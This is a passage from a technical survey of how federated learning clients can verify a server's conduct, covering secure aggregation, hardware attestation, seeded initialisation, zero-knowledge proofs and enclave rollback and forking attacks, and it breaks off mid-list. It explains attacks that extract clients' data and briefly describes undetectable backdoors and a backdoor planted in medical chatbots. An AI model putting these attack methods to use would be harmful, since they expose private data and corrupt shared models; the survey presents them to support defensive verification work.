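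Lying about the lists does not help the server. Suppose the threshold is four, only D has a non-zero value at some position, and the arithmetic wraps at 100. D's value is 4 and its mask is 30, so the sum is 34. The server falsely reports that A, B and C also contributed. Their masks would have been 11, 25 and 40, so the decryptors add all four masks and return 106, which wraps to 6. The server subtracts 6 from 34 and gets 28. It learns nothing about D's value from this, because A, B and C never added their masks to the sum.

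Clients that the server controls can falsely claim to have contributed and can tell the server their masks, so the threshold has to allow for them. If the server might control 10 clients and the designers want at least 20 honest contributors, they set the threshold at 30.

With 256 clients and extra masks on a tenth of the update, users sent and received 21% more data than in *Flamingo*, and the server 7% more. The overhead rises with the share of the update that the protocol covers. At 40%, computation took up to 6.4 times as long for users and, when many decryptors dropped out, 2.9 times as long for the server. To keep the lists of positions short, clients also round small values to zero, and the test results are based on the assumption that about 5% of the values remain nonzero.

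To save work, the protocol covers only selected fully connected layers, usually near the input or output, because most known attacks extract data there. It should hide the gradients produced by the trap-weights and MAUI attacks when a neuron activates for only one client.

Suimon and colleagues also list the attack by Fowl and colleagues as one their protocol could prevent, but it seems to stop only one version. In the brightness example, the first neuron has three contributors and the second has two. With a threshold of two, the server receives both gradients, subtracts one from the other and recovers A's image as before. B's and C's images stay mixed together, because the server would need the third neuron's gradient to separate them. The protocol would stop the version designed for federated averaging. In that version, each neuron produces a gradient only for images within its own narrow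 range of brightness.

The protocol is not designed to prevent the server from inferring labels or other properties of a client's data, and it has no effect on a backdoor that the server plants after aggregation.

### What a client would need to know about the weights' origin

Since tests on the weights can miss a careful attacker, a client needs evidence of how the server produced them. That evidence has to start with the network's design and starting weights. If the weights started at random values, the client needs to know that the server did not choose those values to suit an attack. If they came from earlier training, the client needs to know what data the server used and what the training optimized for. Evidence that training took place is not enough, because MAUI's weights are trained too.

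In each later round, the client needs to know that the server started from the previous model, combined the updates it received according to the agreed rule, and did nothing else before releasing the result. The last condition rules out the backdoor by Zhu and colleagues, which took only one extra training run. Harmful updates from clients, including fake clients that the server controls, can still enter the model because correct aggregation includes them.

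A client cannot confirm any of this by repeating the calculation, because secure aggregation hides the other clients' updates from it. The server could publish the weighted average of the gradients, G, so that anyone who knew the step size η could check that wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηG. But a server that has already chosen a harmful wₜ₊₁ can simply work backwards:

G = (wₜ − wₜ₊₁) / η

The published numbers would then agree perfectly, even though G has nothing to do with what the clients sent.

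## Attesting how weights were initialised and updated

A server that publishes only its results can invent a calculation to fit them, so clients need evidence about the calculation. If the inputs are public and the calculation takes little compute, clients can repeat it. Otherwise, the server can run it on hardware that signs a statement about which program ran, or supply a mathematical proof that the result is correct.

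### What the hardware signs

Enclaves like those in the warehouse design rely on a processor feature called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which keeps out even the machine's administrators and operating system. Intel's SGX isolates part of an application, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, where most training of large models happens.

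Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program an enclave is running:

1. The developers publish the program's source code. Anyone can build it and compute the hash it should have, which is called the reference value.
2. When the server loads the program, the hardware hashes the code and its initial state. The result is called the measurement.
3. The program asks the hardware for a report and supplies some data to include, such as a hash of the model's weights.
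4. The hardware signs the measurement and the data together, using a private key that the machine's owner should not be able to extract. The signed report is called evidence.
5. The client checks the signature. A certificate from the manufacturer, called an endorsement, confirms that the key belongs to a genuine processor. The client then compares the measurement with the reference value.

Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2026 review of verifiable federated learning, write the calculation as:

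m = H(code ‖ config ‖ init)

q = Sign(sk, m ‖ nonce ‖ ud)

Here m is the measurement, sk is the hardware's private key and ud is the data the program supplies. The client supplies a fresh random number as the nonce so that the server cannot reuse an old report.

Federated learning systems have used attestation for several years. In *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (2021), the certificates for the program that combines updates lead back to AMD's root certificate. *Papaya* (2021), a paper on Meta's system, describes publishing the enclave's source code so that outsiders can rebuild it and check the hash. The attestation report's data field holds a hash of the protocol's public parameters, and clients send nothing until they have a valid report.

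The hardware signs whatever the program puts in the data field. If the program draws random weights and hashes them, the report links those weights to that program. If it copies a hash that the server's operator typed in, the report is still valid but is no evidence of where the weights came from. Someone therefore has to read the source code to find out which it does. Rizzini and colleagues point out that attestation identifies the code when it is loaded, and that confirming the code does what it should takes a separate review.

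### A random start that the server cannot choose

Models that clients train from scratch start with random weights, which a program generates from a short number called a seed. Boenisch and colleagues found that even ordinary random weights leak some training images, and some seeds will produce weights that leak more than average. If the server can choose the seed, it can try a million and keep the one whose weights leak the most.

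Clients could test whether the starting weights look random. *A2-DIDM* (2024), a paper on proving ownership of models, checks that the starting weights in each layer follow the expected distribution and are independent of one another. But according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), such tests are loose enough that an attacker can pass them with starting weights it has chosen.

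That 2023 paper is about developers who want to prove which data they trained on. It proposes calculating the seed from the dataset, so that changing a single bit of the data gives an unrelated seed. A federated learning server does not have the clients' data, but it could use a public source of random numbers, like the one from which *NOMAI* assigns clients to committees. The order of events is important:

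1. On Monday, the server enters the initialisation program and the model's architecture in a public ledger. The entry also names a future output of the random source, such as the first one after noon on Tuesday.
2. On Tuesday, the source publishes its number, b. The seed is s = H(b ‖ H(code) ‖ task name).
3. The program runs in an enclave, computes s and draws the starting weights w₀. It puts H(task name ‖ s ‖ H(w₀)) in the data field of its report.
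4. The server adds the report and H(w₀) to the ledger.

If the server knew b before publishing the code, it could keep changing the code until the weights suited it, for example by filling the layers in a different order.

A client then makes five checks:

- The ledger entry for the code is older than b.
- A genuine processor signed the report.
- The measurement matches the reference value for the published code.
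- The seed in the report is the one the client gets when it computes s from b. This catches an operator who gave the enclave a false value of b.
- The hash of the weights it downloaded matches the one in the report.

Clients don't need to send a nonce in this case, because nobody could have produced a report containing s before b was public. One report can therefore serve every client in the task.

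The server still has one way to influence the draw. It could register 1,000 tasks on Monday, look at all 1,000 sets of weights on Tuesday, and continue with the one it prefers. The abandoned entries would remain in the ledger, where observers could notice the pattern only if they looked for it.

All the parts of this protocol exist, but no published federated learning system appears to combine them to attest initialisation. The closest work, the 2023 paper, is about centralised training.

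### When clients can rerun the program

If the seed, the program and the weights are all public, hardware attestation adds nothing. A phone can draw 20 million random weights in about a second and compare them with the ones it received. It could even skip the first download and generate the weights itself, replacing an 80-megabyte file with a 32-byte seed.

For this to work, every device must get exactly the same numbers. Programs often use logarithms and cosines to turn evenly spread random numbers into a bell-shaped distribution, and software libraries may round these functions' results differently in the last digit. The published program would therefore have to specify the arithmetic exactly.

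Anyone can also check past claims about initialisation if developers publish their early weights. PolyPythias is a family of small language models made for studying how random choices affect training. Three of its models were supposed to share the original model's data order but start from different seeds. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the published files. At step 0, the weights differed from the original model's by a relative distance of about √2, as expected for two unrelated random draws of the same size. By step 1, they were identical to the original model's weights, apparently because something had reset them. A report on the step 0 file would have been accurate, but the models did not train from those weights.

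Attestation is more useful when outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, for example because the weights are secret. In *NOMAI*, clients never see the model. The server could commit to a secret key k on Monday, and the attested program could compute the seed from k and b. Clients would then know the server had not chosen the hidden weights, although they could not generate the weights themselves.

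A secret seed also has to stay secret after training. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) shows how to recover a seed from weights that training left unchanged, apart from a slight, predictable shrinking at each training step. In one case, 833 such weights gave enough equations to solve for all 19,968 unknown bits in the random number generator. Anyone with the seed could regenerate every starting weight. The attack relies on a generator whose steps are linear operations on bits, so a server should use a cryptographic generator and a long seed to protect against it.

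Repeating a calculation can also take too much computation, or give slightly different results on different machines. *PoTS* (2025) proposes that an auditor rerun individual training steps from a recipe that lists the random seeds, software and hardware, then measure the distance between the original and rerun weights. *OPFL* (2026) applies a similar idea to clients' gradients and rejects differences larger than a measured tolerance. A cheat can still make changes small enough to pass, as with the tolerance ε that Boitier and colleagues allow between servers.

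### Pretrained starting weights

A public seed is little help to a federation that starts from a pretrained model. An attested program can load the file, hash it and include the hash in its report. This shows only which file the program loaded, and clients can find that out by hashing their own copies. The frozen layers in the MAUI attack, which the server trains so that it can reconstruct clients' images, would pass this check.

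If the server starts from a model that an independent organisation released for general use, clients can compare its hash with that of the publisher's copy to confirm that the server hasn't altered it. The publisher could still have planted something in the model, but probably not to help this particular server attack these clients.

Inspecting the weights file cannot rule out a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way for a model's creator to train in a secret backdoor that nobody else can feasibly find, even with all the weights. The honest and backdoored models come from almost identical probability distributions. If the total variation distance between these distributions were 0.01 and both kinds of model were equally likely, no test could correctly identify the kind more than 50.5% of the time.

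*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that language models initialised from different random seeds had different statistical fingerprints, which were still detectable after training on about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). If a developer had drawn the starting weights from a public seed, a test like this could support the claim that the finished model was trained from those weights. But a server that trained the model a little further to add a backdoor would probably leave the fingerprint in place.

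For stronger evidence, the developer would have to attest the training itself, including the data, the code and the objective. The hardware has to sign its reports during training, so nobody can add them to an existing model later.

Rerunning a sample of training steps takes less compute than rerunning them all, but it easily misses a brief change. An auditor who reran 1,000 of 100,000 steps, chosen at random, would have a 1% chance of catching a single altered step. The backdoor that Zhu and colleagues planted in medical chatbots took only a few minutes of extra training.

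### Covering every later round

The server can still alter the weights after an honest, attested initialisation. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes an attack in which the server changes the parameters it sends and clients train on them without checking. The attack needs no extra layers or public data, and the server could carry it out in any later round.

The evidence therefore has to cover every round, and the hash of each round's output has to match the hash of the next round's input. Otherwise, the server could swap in another model between two correctly computed rounds.

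### An enclave that signs each round's model

*Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (Zheng, Lai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which every message from the server to the clients comes from an enclave. They assume a "transparent enclave", meaning that the server's owner can read everything it processes but cannot change how it runs. This is suitable because clients mask their updates before sending them, so the enclave never handles an unmasked update.

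The enclave creates a pair of signing keys when it starts and puts the public key in the data field of its attestation report. Clients check the report once and then check only ordinary signatures, which is much faster.

To set up the masks, each client then signs the public key that the others will use to derive shared masks with it. The enclave checks these signatures before passing on the list of keys. This stops the server from substituting false keys, provided the enclave has a correct record of which signing key belongs to which client.

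A training round works like this:

1. The enclave signs the round number, the list of selected clients and the current weights.
2. Each selected client verifies the signature and stops if it is invalid.
3. The client trains, masks its update, and signs it along with the round number.
4. The enclave checks the clients' signatures, adds the updates and computes the new weights. It signs these with the next round number and the next list of clients.

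If the program signs only one model per round, two clients with valid signatures for round 7 have the same weights. They also know that the approved program computed those weights from signed updates. This guarantee holds only if both clients use the same enclave and it has never returned to an earlier state.

The first signed message contains the starting weights w₀. The protocol does not specify how the program should choose them, but if the program drew them from a public seed, the chain would also cover initialisation.

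The enclave adds very little to the server's work. Aggregation took 1.005 times as long as in the same system without an enclave for a model with 23 million parameters, and 1.013 times as long for one with 14 million. There was no measurable difference for a model with about 22,000 parameters. Enclaves slow down when they run out of protected memory, so Zheng and colleagues store the masked updates outside it and have the enclave read and verify them one at a time.

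Clients do much more work. Masking an update took a few seconds for the small model and several minutes for the larger ones, because each client computes a separate mask for every parameter and every other selected client. Dividing clients into groups of ten reduced the masking time, but it also reveals each group's sum to the server.

An enclave can guarantee how it processes its inputs, but the server's owner controls which inputs reach it. *DIST-FL* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who lets through updates from 50 of 75 clients and leaves out the 25 that have pictures of trucks. The enclave combines the 50 updates correctly, but the model learns little about trucks.

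This control over inputs also appears to weaken privacy in the 2022 design. The server could withhold client C's masked update from the enclave, so that the enclave reports C as missing, and then unmask the update with the values that the other clients send. The 2017 protocol prevents this false-dropout attack with a second, private mask, but Zheng and colleagues use only shared masks.

### A graph of attested steps

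The enclave's signing key is another weak point. If the server's owner can read everything in the enclave, they can also read the key and use it to sign any weights.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2026) proposes a design that keeps no secrets in the enclave. This version of an enclave, called an exclave, guarantees that the owner cannot interfere with the program but does not try to hide the program's data. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor that no software can read.

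The system divides federated learning into small tasks and runs each in its own exclave. Clients run one task that trains the model and another that adds noise for privacy. The server runs one that combines the updates and another that computes the next model. Each time a task runs, the security processor signs a record containing the hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs.

An auditor joins the records into a graph by matching the output of one task with the input of another. Suppose two hospitals take part, and we shorten each hash to two characters and leave out the noise tasks:

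| Task | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Server computes new model | Combined update 5c | Model a3 |
| Hospital A trains | Model a3, dataset d1 | Update 71 |
| Hospital B trains | Model f9, dataset d2 | Update 2e |
| Server combines updates | Updates 71 and 2e | Combined update b8 |

Hospital A trained on model a3, which the approved program produced. Hospital B trained on model f9, which does not appear as the output of any task. Either the server sent B a different model, or someone altered the model on the way.

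The auditor also compares each program's hash with a list of approved hashes and checks the shape of the graph. A connection is missing if the server leaves out a hospital's update, and a dataset's hash changes if the hospital alters the dataset between rounds. None of these checks require the hospitals to show the auditor their data.

None of the standard tasks produces the starting weights, so the first model in the graph would have no recorded origin. An extra task could supply one by drawing the weights from a public seed. For a pretrained model, this task could only record the hash of the file it loaded, unless the developer had used a similar system for the original training.

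Guo and colleagues aim to detect cheating, not to prevent it. If the audit takes place after training, the server may already have read hospital B's update by the time B learns that it received a different model. The audit is fast enough to run during training. With 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, checking the signatures and building the graph took 19 seconds in total, or about 19 milliseconds per round. Hospitals could therefore publish their training records first and upload their updates only after the auditor had compared the records, but they would have to wait for the slowest hospital.

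Exclaves also don't hide updates from the server. In the experiments, clients protect their updates by adding noise. According to the paper, the system could also work with secure aggregation, in which case the server's tasks would handle only masked updates.

The tests used four clients and one server on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and each job ran for ten rounds. The table shows how much training slowed compared with ordinary virtual machines. The middle column covers a simpler arrangement that runs each participant's whole system in one protected virtual machine and does not record individual steps.

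| Model | One protected machine per participant | VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (images) | 7% | 11% |
| VGG9 (images) | 4% | 9% |
| MobileBERT (text) | 4% | 5% |
| BERT (text) | 4% | 9% |
| DistilGPT2 (text) | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 (text) | About 4% | Under 10% |

Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds. Hashing took 687 milliseconds per gigabyte, so hashing GPT-2's 124 million parameters, at four bytes each, would take about a third of a second. Much of the remaining overhead came from sending models between the separate machines.

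Real exclaves would need changes to AMD's firmware that only AMD can make, so the researchers got these figures from a substitute: existing SEV-SNP machines with a virtual security chip, which runs as software inside the protected machine. They expect the substitute's speed to be similar but describe its security as slightly weaker. Every client also needs this kind of server hardware, which is realistic for hospitals or banks but not for phones.

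A record proves that the program ran at least once with those inputs and produced that output. The server could run the same program again with other inputs and get a second valid record, so the auditor also needs to know that nobody has withheld any records.

### Clients that attest to the server

Some systems use attestation in the opposite direction, with clients proving to the server that they trained properly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, Sentinel, in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. They had in mind military devices that an enemy might take over to corrupt the shared model.

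Each client runs a small recorder in a TEE alongside its normal training program. The recorder tracks which parts of the program run and how important values change, including the weights, gradients and step size. At the end of the round, the TEE signs this record together with the client's update and a random challenge from the server. The challenge prevents the client from reusing an old report. The server discards any update whose record differs from what the program should have done.

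In tests with image models, Sentinel blocked every targeted attack. On Raspberry Pi computers, it increased training time by about 9 to 20% and memory use by less than 1%. The server needed at most about 6 milliseconds to check each report.

Sentinel assumes that the server is honest, so it does not protect clients from tampered weights. A client could prove that it had trained a model designed to expose its data. Each record covers the weights that the device received, so the records would be more useful to clients if they could see one another's. The training records in VerifiableFL serve this purpose.

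"Attested federated learning" may therefore refer to attestation in either direction. Anyone concerned about a client's privacy needs to know whether the client receives evidence about the server or only supplies evidence about itself.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. For example, a server could prove that three hidden numbers add to 21 and match the commitments that clients A, B and C published, without revealing that they are 5, 7 and 9. The proof relies on mathematics instead of a processor, so clients do not have to trust Intel or AMD. It can also stay valid for longer than an attestation report, since an auditor who checks a report years later depends on the manufacturer's certificates and online services.

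Rizzini and colleagues compared 13 systems, seven based on cryptographic proofs and six on TEEs. In zkFL, one of these systems, clients send the server their updates and commitments to them, and the server proves that it added the committed updates correctly. Before the next round, each client checks that the blockchain has accepted the result. Another system, VerifBFL, proves the aggregation with a newer technique that builds up one proof step by step.

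The table gives the time each system needed per round to prove or attest the aggregation, as reported in the original papers. The systems ran on different hardware and with different numbers of clients, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| System | Evidence | Model and clients | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkFL | Proof | ResNet-18, 32 clients | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
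| zkFL | Proof | ResNet-50, 32 clients | 55 minutes | 27 minutes |
| VerifBFL | Proof | Small image network, 5 clients | 2.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Kalapaaking and colleagues | TEE | VGG-16, 40 clients | 2.7 seconds | Not reported |
| VerifiableFL | TEE | GPT-2, 4 clients | 5 seconds | Not reported |

Adding 15 minutes per round would lengthen a 100-round hospital project by about a day, and the 10,000 rounds that some phone models need by more than three months. TEEs are therefore more practical for large models at present, while proofs suit small models or projects with few rounds.

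Proving that clients trained correctly takes far longer than proving aggregation. Rizzini and colleagues cite proving times of 6 to 22 minutes for a single training step on medium-sized image networks. A client that took 50 steps per round would need at least five hours to prove them. But clients worried about a dishonest server mainly need proof of what the server did, so they can avoid these long proofs.

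The review divides the possible guarantees into seven claims, four about clients and three about the server. None of the 13 systems offers all seven. Ten address whether the server combined updates correctly, but only three address whether it showed everyone the same result. Rizzini and colleagues rate the guarantee that everyone sees the same result as one of the easiest to add, because the server only has to put its result in a shared record.

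None of the seven claims covers where the starting weights came from. In the review's model of federated learning, the record of a training run begins with the initial weights or a commitment to them, and each later claim takes the previous weights as given. A server could therefore start from harmful weights, compute every later round correctly, and satisfy all seven claims.

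## Old states and duplicate enclaves

A server can give two clients different models, each with a valid attestation report. It starts two enclaves with the same approved program, sends half the clients' updates to each, and returns each enclave's model to the clients whose updates went into it. Both enclaves run correctly, so both reports are accurate. A client that checks its report learns which program produced its weights, but not whether another copy of the program produced different weights or whether a later model already exists.

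*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains and found new attacks of this kind on three that were already in use. In Phala, one of the three, an attacker could run two copies of a program under the same address and choose which copy answered each request, without clients being able to tell the copies apart.

### Rollback and forking

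In a rollback, the server restarts an enclave from an old state. In forking, which many papers call cloning, the server runs several copies of an enclave from the same state.

Suppose a model is a single number, equal to 100 after round 1. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can read them, and the enclave adds them to the model. After each round, the enclave saves the model and its own keys to disk. In round 2, clients A, B and C send 5, 7 and 9, so the model becomes 121. In round 3, the updates add up to 6 and the model becomes 127.

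The server then restarts the enclave and gives it the file from round 1, so the enclave's next round is again round 2. The server submits A's and B's encrypted updates again, but replaces C's with a zero from a fake client. The enclave signs 112 as the result of round 2, although it has already signed 121 for that round. The difference between the two results is C's update, 9.

To fork the enclave instead, the server starts a second copy from the round 1 file and keeps both copies running. It sends A and B to the first copy, and C to the second along with some fake clients that contribute zeros.

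| After round | Model from copy 1 | Model from copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 112 | 109 |
| 3 | 118 | 113 |

After round 3, A has a signed model of 118 and C has a signed model of 113. The server can also read each of C's updates from the changes in copy 2.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications that use Intel's SGX enclaves and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Two of the 14 use an enclave to hide which user sent a request, and an attacker could weaken that protection by dividing the users among several copies of the enclave. Dividing clients this way weakens secure aggregation too.

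### Why encrypting the saved state is not enough

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so a program that has to survive crashes must save its state on a disk that the server controls. Processors provide a feature called sealing, which encrypts the saved state with a key that depends on the machine and the program, so the server cannot read it or alter it without detection.

However, last week's sealed file is just as authentic as today's. Copies of a program on the same machine also derive the same sealing key, so they can all open the same files. According to Briongos and colleagues, Intel acknowledges that its hardware cannot distinguish the copies.

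*Nimble* (Angel, Basu et al., 2023) gives an example from the messaging service Signal, which lets users back up secret keys under a short PIN. An enclave counts wrong guesses and enforces a limit. A dishonest cloud provider could make a few guesses, crash the enclave, restore a saved file with the old count and guess again.

*Chimera* (2026) reports that Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, though newer, still cannot guarantee that a restarted program resumes its latest state.

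### Saving nothing

An enclave that never saves its state has no old file for the server to restore, but the federation loses its progress whenever the enclave crashes. The server can still start several copies at once. Seven of the 14 vulnerable applications saved no state.

Clients can tell such copies apart if each copy creates a new signing key when it starts and never saves that key. The design by Zheng and colleagues, in which an enclave signs every message to the clients, already creates its keys at start-up. Clients would also have to agree on which key to accept, for example by looking it up in a public ledger. After a crash, the federation has to approve a new key, and a server that could approve one by itself could start a new copy at any time.

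### Hardware counters

A monotonic counter is a number in hardware that can only increase. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter by one and writes the new value into the saved file. After a restart, it rejects any file whose value does not match the counter.

*ROTE* (Matetic et al., 2017) tested the counters that Intel then provided for SGX. Each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. These limits are serious for a busy database, but a training run of 10,000 rounds, with one increment per round, would use only about 1% of those writes.

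Reliability is a bigger concern for federated learning. Removing the battery that preserves the computer's basic settings erased all the counters. Each counter is also tied to one machine, so another machine cannot take over if that one fails. Wilde and colleagues note that most platforms no longer support counters, and *CVM-Store* (2026) says that protected virtual machines lack them and need an outside party's help.

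Counters do not prevent forking either. If two copies load the latest file at the same moment, both pass the counter check and can keep running. Three of the 14 vulnerable applications had counters.

Briongos and colleagues developed a way for an enclave to detect its own copies. The enclave fills certain parts of the processor's cache and measures how often another program pushes its data out. Copies use the same parts, so they push out one another's data in a recognisable pattern. The method works on existing cloud machines, but it cannot detect a copy on a different machine.

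### Groups of enclaves

Enclaves on several machines can keep track of each other's latest state. In ROTE, an enclave that saves its state sends a new counter value to the others and retrieves that value from them after a restart. The group needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines to withstand f compromised machines and u unreachable ones. If f and u are both 1, the group needs four machines, and three must confirm each update. As with the witnesses of a log, any two sets of three then share at least one uncompromised machine, which has the latest value.

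An update took only 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, but the server could defeat the system by resetting every machine in the group. *No Forking Way* (2023) adds that an attacker could fork the group itself during set-up.

Nimble keeps a ledger in ordinary cloud storage and uses a few enclaves, called endorsers, to keep track of the latest entry. An application's enclave requests that entry by sending a fresh random number, and accepts the answer only if more than half of the endorsers have signed the entry together with that number. Each position in the ledger can hold only one entry, so if two copies of an enclave both try to record round 7, only one succeeds.

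Endorsers keep their state only in memory. If more than half of them crash, the server still cannot pass off an old entry as the latest, but the service stops. Customers then have to approve a restart from a saved copy of the ledger, which may be out of date. Writing an entry took little time compared with a training round. With three endorsers in separate data centres, it typically took 30 to 40 milliseconds on Microsoft's cloud storage and occasionally two seconds.

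*Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes CCF, which runs the whole ledger inside a group of enclaves. Microsoft uses it for its commercial service Azure Confidential Ledger. Angel and colleagues count about 55,500 lines of code that users have to trust in CCF, compared with 2,300 in Nimble and 1,100 in ROTE. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) says the developers changed CCF's consensus protocol so much that it became "an unproven algorithm", and sets out to verify it.

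Some systems let a crashed member reload its state from disk, which makes recovery easier but allows the server to roll back the members themselves. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) presents a recovery method that needs neither disks nor counters, as long as rollbacks do not happen too often. Google's system, *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), also uses a group of enclaves.

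### A ledger outside the enclaves

An enclave can also rebuild its state by replaying the entries of a ledger that other organisations run, or write a hash of its state to that ledger after every round. Training then stops whenever the ledger is unavailable, and clients have to trust that the ledger's operators or witnesses will not collude with the server.

Some blockchains are also slow. Wilde and colleagues report that blocks are on average 12 seconds apart on Ethereum and 10 minutes apart on Bitcoin. If each round had to wait for one Bitcoin block, a 10,000-round run would take at least 69 days.

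The server controls the enclave's network connection, so it can show the enclave an old copy of the ledger. The enclave can sign each answer together with the number and hash of the latest block it has seen, which clients then compare with the ledger to detect an old copy. The hash also helps clients detect when a blockchain has temporarily split into two branches and the server has shown each copy of the enclave a different one.

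Forward-only protection can also hinder an honest server, which may need to return to round 40 if faulty updates ruin the model in round 43. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes allowing rollbacks that follow an agreed policy and recording each one in a tamper-evident log. In federated learning, the log could record that round 44 starts from round 40's model. The record of who took part should still include rounds 41 to 43, because the server has already used those clients' data.

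### Clients as the memory

A small federation can rely on its members to remember the latest state. In FastKitten, a blockchain system that Wilde and colleagues examined, every client signs the last state it knows at the start of a round. The enclave continues only if the signed states match its own. Hospitals could do the same, but they would have to trust one another, and one absent hospital would stop the round.

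*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) adapts the idea to phones. A new random sample of clients audits the enclave each round. The system is designed for a method of adding noise that makes rollback and forking especially dangerous.

#### Noise that depends on earlier rounds

Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about any one person, usually by adding noise. Many methods draw fresh noise in every round and need to choose participants at random, which is difficult when phones connect and disconnect. DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader) does not need random selection. It links the noise in each round to earlier noise so that some of the noise cancels later.

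In this simplified example, z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent random numbers.

| Round | Fresh noise | Linked noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | z₁ |
| 2 | z₂ | z₂ − ½z₁ |
| 3 | z₃ | z₃ − ½z₂ |
| Total | z₁ + z₂ + z₃ | ½z₁ + ½z₂ + z₃ |

The total matters because the model accumulates the updates from every round. The random numbers have to be somewhat larger to give the same privacy, but the model still ends up with less noise. In general, the noise for round i is row i of

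ζC⁻¹Z

where Z is a table of random numbers with one row per round, C determines how the rounds are linked, and ζ is the maximum size of a client's update.

The program therefore has to keep the earlier random numbers. It also has to record which clients took part and when, because the privacy calculation limits how often each client can participate.

Suppose the server forks the enclave before a round in which the noise is 37. It gives one copy C's update of 9 along with zeros from fake clients, and gives the other copy only zeros. The results are 46 and 37, and subtracting them removes the noise and reveals C's update.

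Drawing new noise in each copy would not help, because the server could run round 2 many times with zeros and average the results. The values of z₂ would average to about zero and leave −½z₁, from which the server could calculate the noise that protected round 1.

Starting again after a crash is not safe either. The server could pretend that the enclave had crashed while continuing the old run with fake clients. A separate security chip could supply a counter, but the enclave cannot verify whether the chip is in its own machine or is a distant one that the attacker controls.

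#### One proof per round

At the start, the clients agree on a list of everyone's public keys. The enclave draws a secret seed for the noise, seals it, and names the first auditors. The server then keeps a hash chain of the enclave's reports, called the evidence chain. A round works like this:

1. The server starts a new copy of the enclave and gives it the evidence chain, the proposed cohort, the round's settings and a list of available clients.
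2. The enclave verifies the chain and checks that everyone in the cohort may take part. It reads the names of this round's auditors from the latest entry and draws the next round's auditors at random.
3. It produces an attestation report that includes a fresh random number, a hash of the cohort and settings, and a hash of the chain.
4. Each auditor checks the report and confirms that it has never signed for this point in the chain. It then signs the random number.
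5. Once enough auditors have signed, the enclave issues the next entry, which names the new auditors. It collects the cohort's encrypted updates and releases their sum with the noise added.

If the server rolls back the enclave, the auditors for that old point in the chain refuse to sign again. If it forks the enclave, both copies need signatures from the same auditors, and an honest auditor signs for only one.

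The settings include the model's weights, so the cohort can check that everyone is using the same ones. But the server computes each new model outside the enclave and can propose any weights. The chain is not evidence of how the server produced them, though the noise limits what the server can learn from harmful weights.

#### Choosing auditors at random

The enclave has to choose the auditors, because the server would pick fake clients that sign for both copies. Suppose 10% of clients are corrupt, and the enclave independently draws eight auditors who must all sign. A fork succeeds only if all eight are corrupt, which has a probability of 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸.

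This is the risk for one round. Over 10,000 rounds, the probability of at least one successful fork rises to about 10⁻⁴. Requiring all eight signatures also makes the system fragile. If each auditor has a 10% chance of dropping out, all eight respond in only 43% of rounds.

Takagi and Hasegawa therefore use more auditors and require signatures from only some of them. For 10 million clients and 10,000 rounds, with 10% of clients corrupt and 10% dropping out, they calculate that each round needs 129 auditors. The probability that a fork succeeds at any point in the run is then at most 10⁻⁸, and so is the probability that dropouts halt the run.

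Requiring 86 signatures would meet both targets. Two copies would need 172 signatures from 129 auditors, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign twice. On average, only about 13 are corrupt. Dropouts would stop the round only if there were at least 44.

The figure of 129 assumes every client is available. In practice, only some phones are available at any time, and the server supplies the list. If only a fifth of clients were available, the corrupt 10% could make up half the list, and each round would need many more auditors. The calculation also depends on a trusted key service to ensure that no more than 10% of the listed clients are corrupt.

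#### Costs and recovery

An auditor downloads 5,038 bytes and sends 64. Each client in the cohort downloads a further 5,194 bytes and sends 144 in addition to its update. A 10,000-round run needs about 1.3 million audits, so only about one client in eight would perform an audit. The enclave's trusted code is about 700 lines, excluding libraries and the aggregation step.

Checking an attestation report requires extra software, which could be difficult to support on many kinds of phone. Takagi and Hasegawa suggest sending the reports to an outside verification service, which clients would then have to trust.

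A crash can also halt training if it happens after the auditors have signed but before the enclave has issued the next entry, because the auditors will not sign for the same point again. To allow recovery, the enclave can draw the next auditors earlier and include their encrypted names in its report. A new copy of the enclave can then decrypt the names and complete the entry, although the round's updates are wasted. If the server obtained the key, it could read the names and keep crashing the enclave until the selection favored it. Letting auditors sign a second, specially marked entry avoids the secret key, but recovery then depends on two successive groups of auditors being available.

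### Combining a ledger with an enclave

Clients can combine a witnessed ledger with an enclave by accepting a model for round 7 only if it matches the ledger's entry for that round and the entry includes a report that the approved program computed it from the round 6 model. Without the report, the server could enter any weights it likes. Without the ledger, it could use the enclave to produce a second set of weights, and clients would have no single history to check them against.

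This stops clients from accepting a duplicate model, but the server can still learn from one. In the rollback example, it found C's update by comparing 121 with 112, and it did not need any client to accept 112. The enclave therefore has to check the ledger before it releases a result:

1. It hashes its inputs, including the previous model, the list of clients and their encrypted updates.
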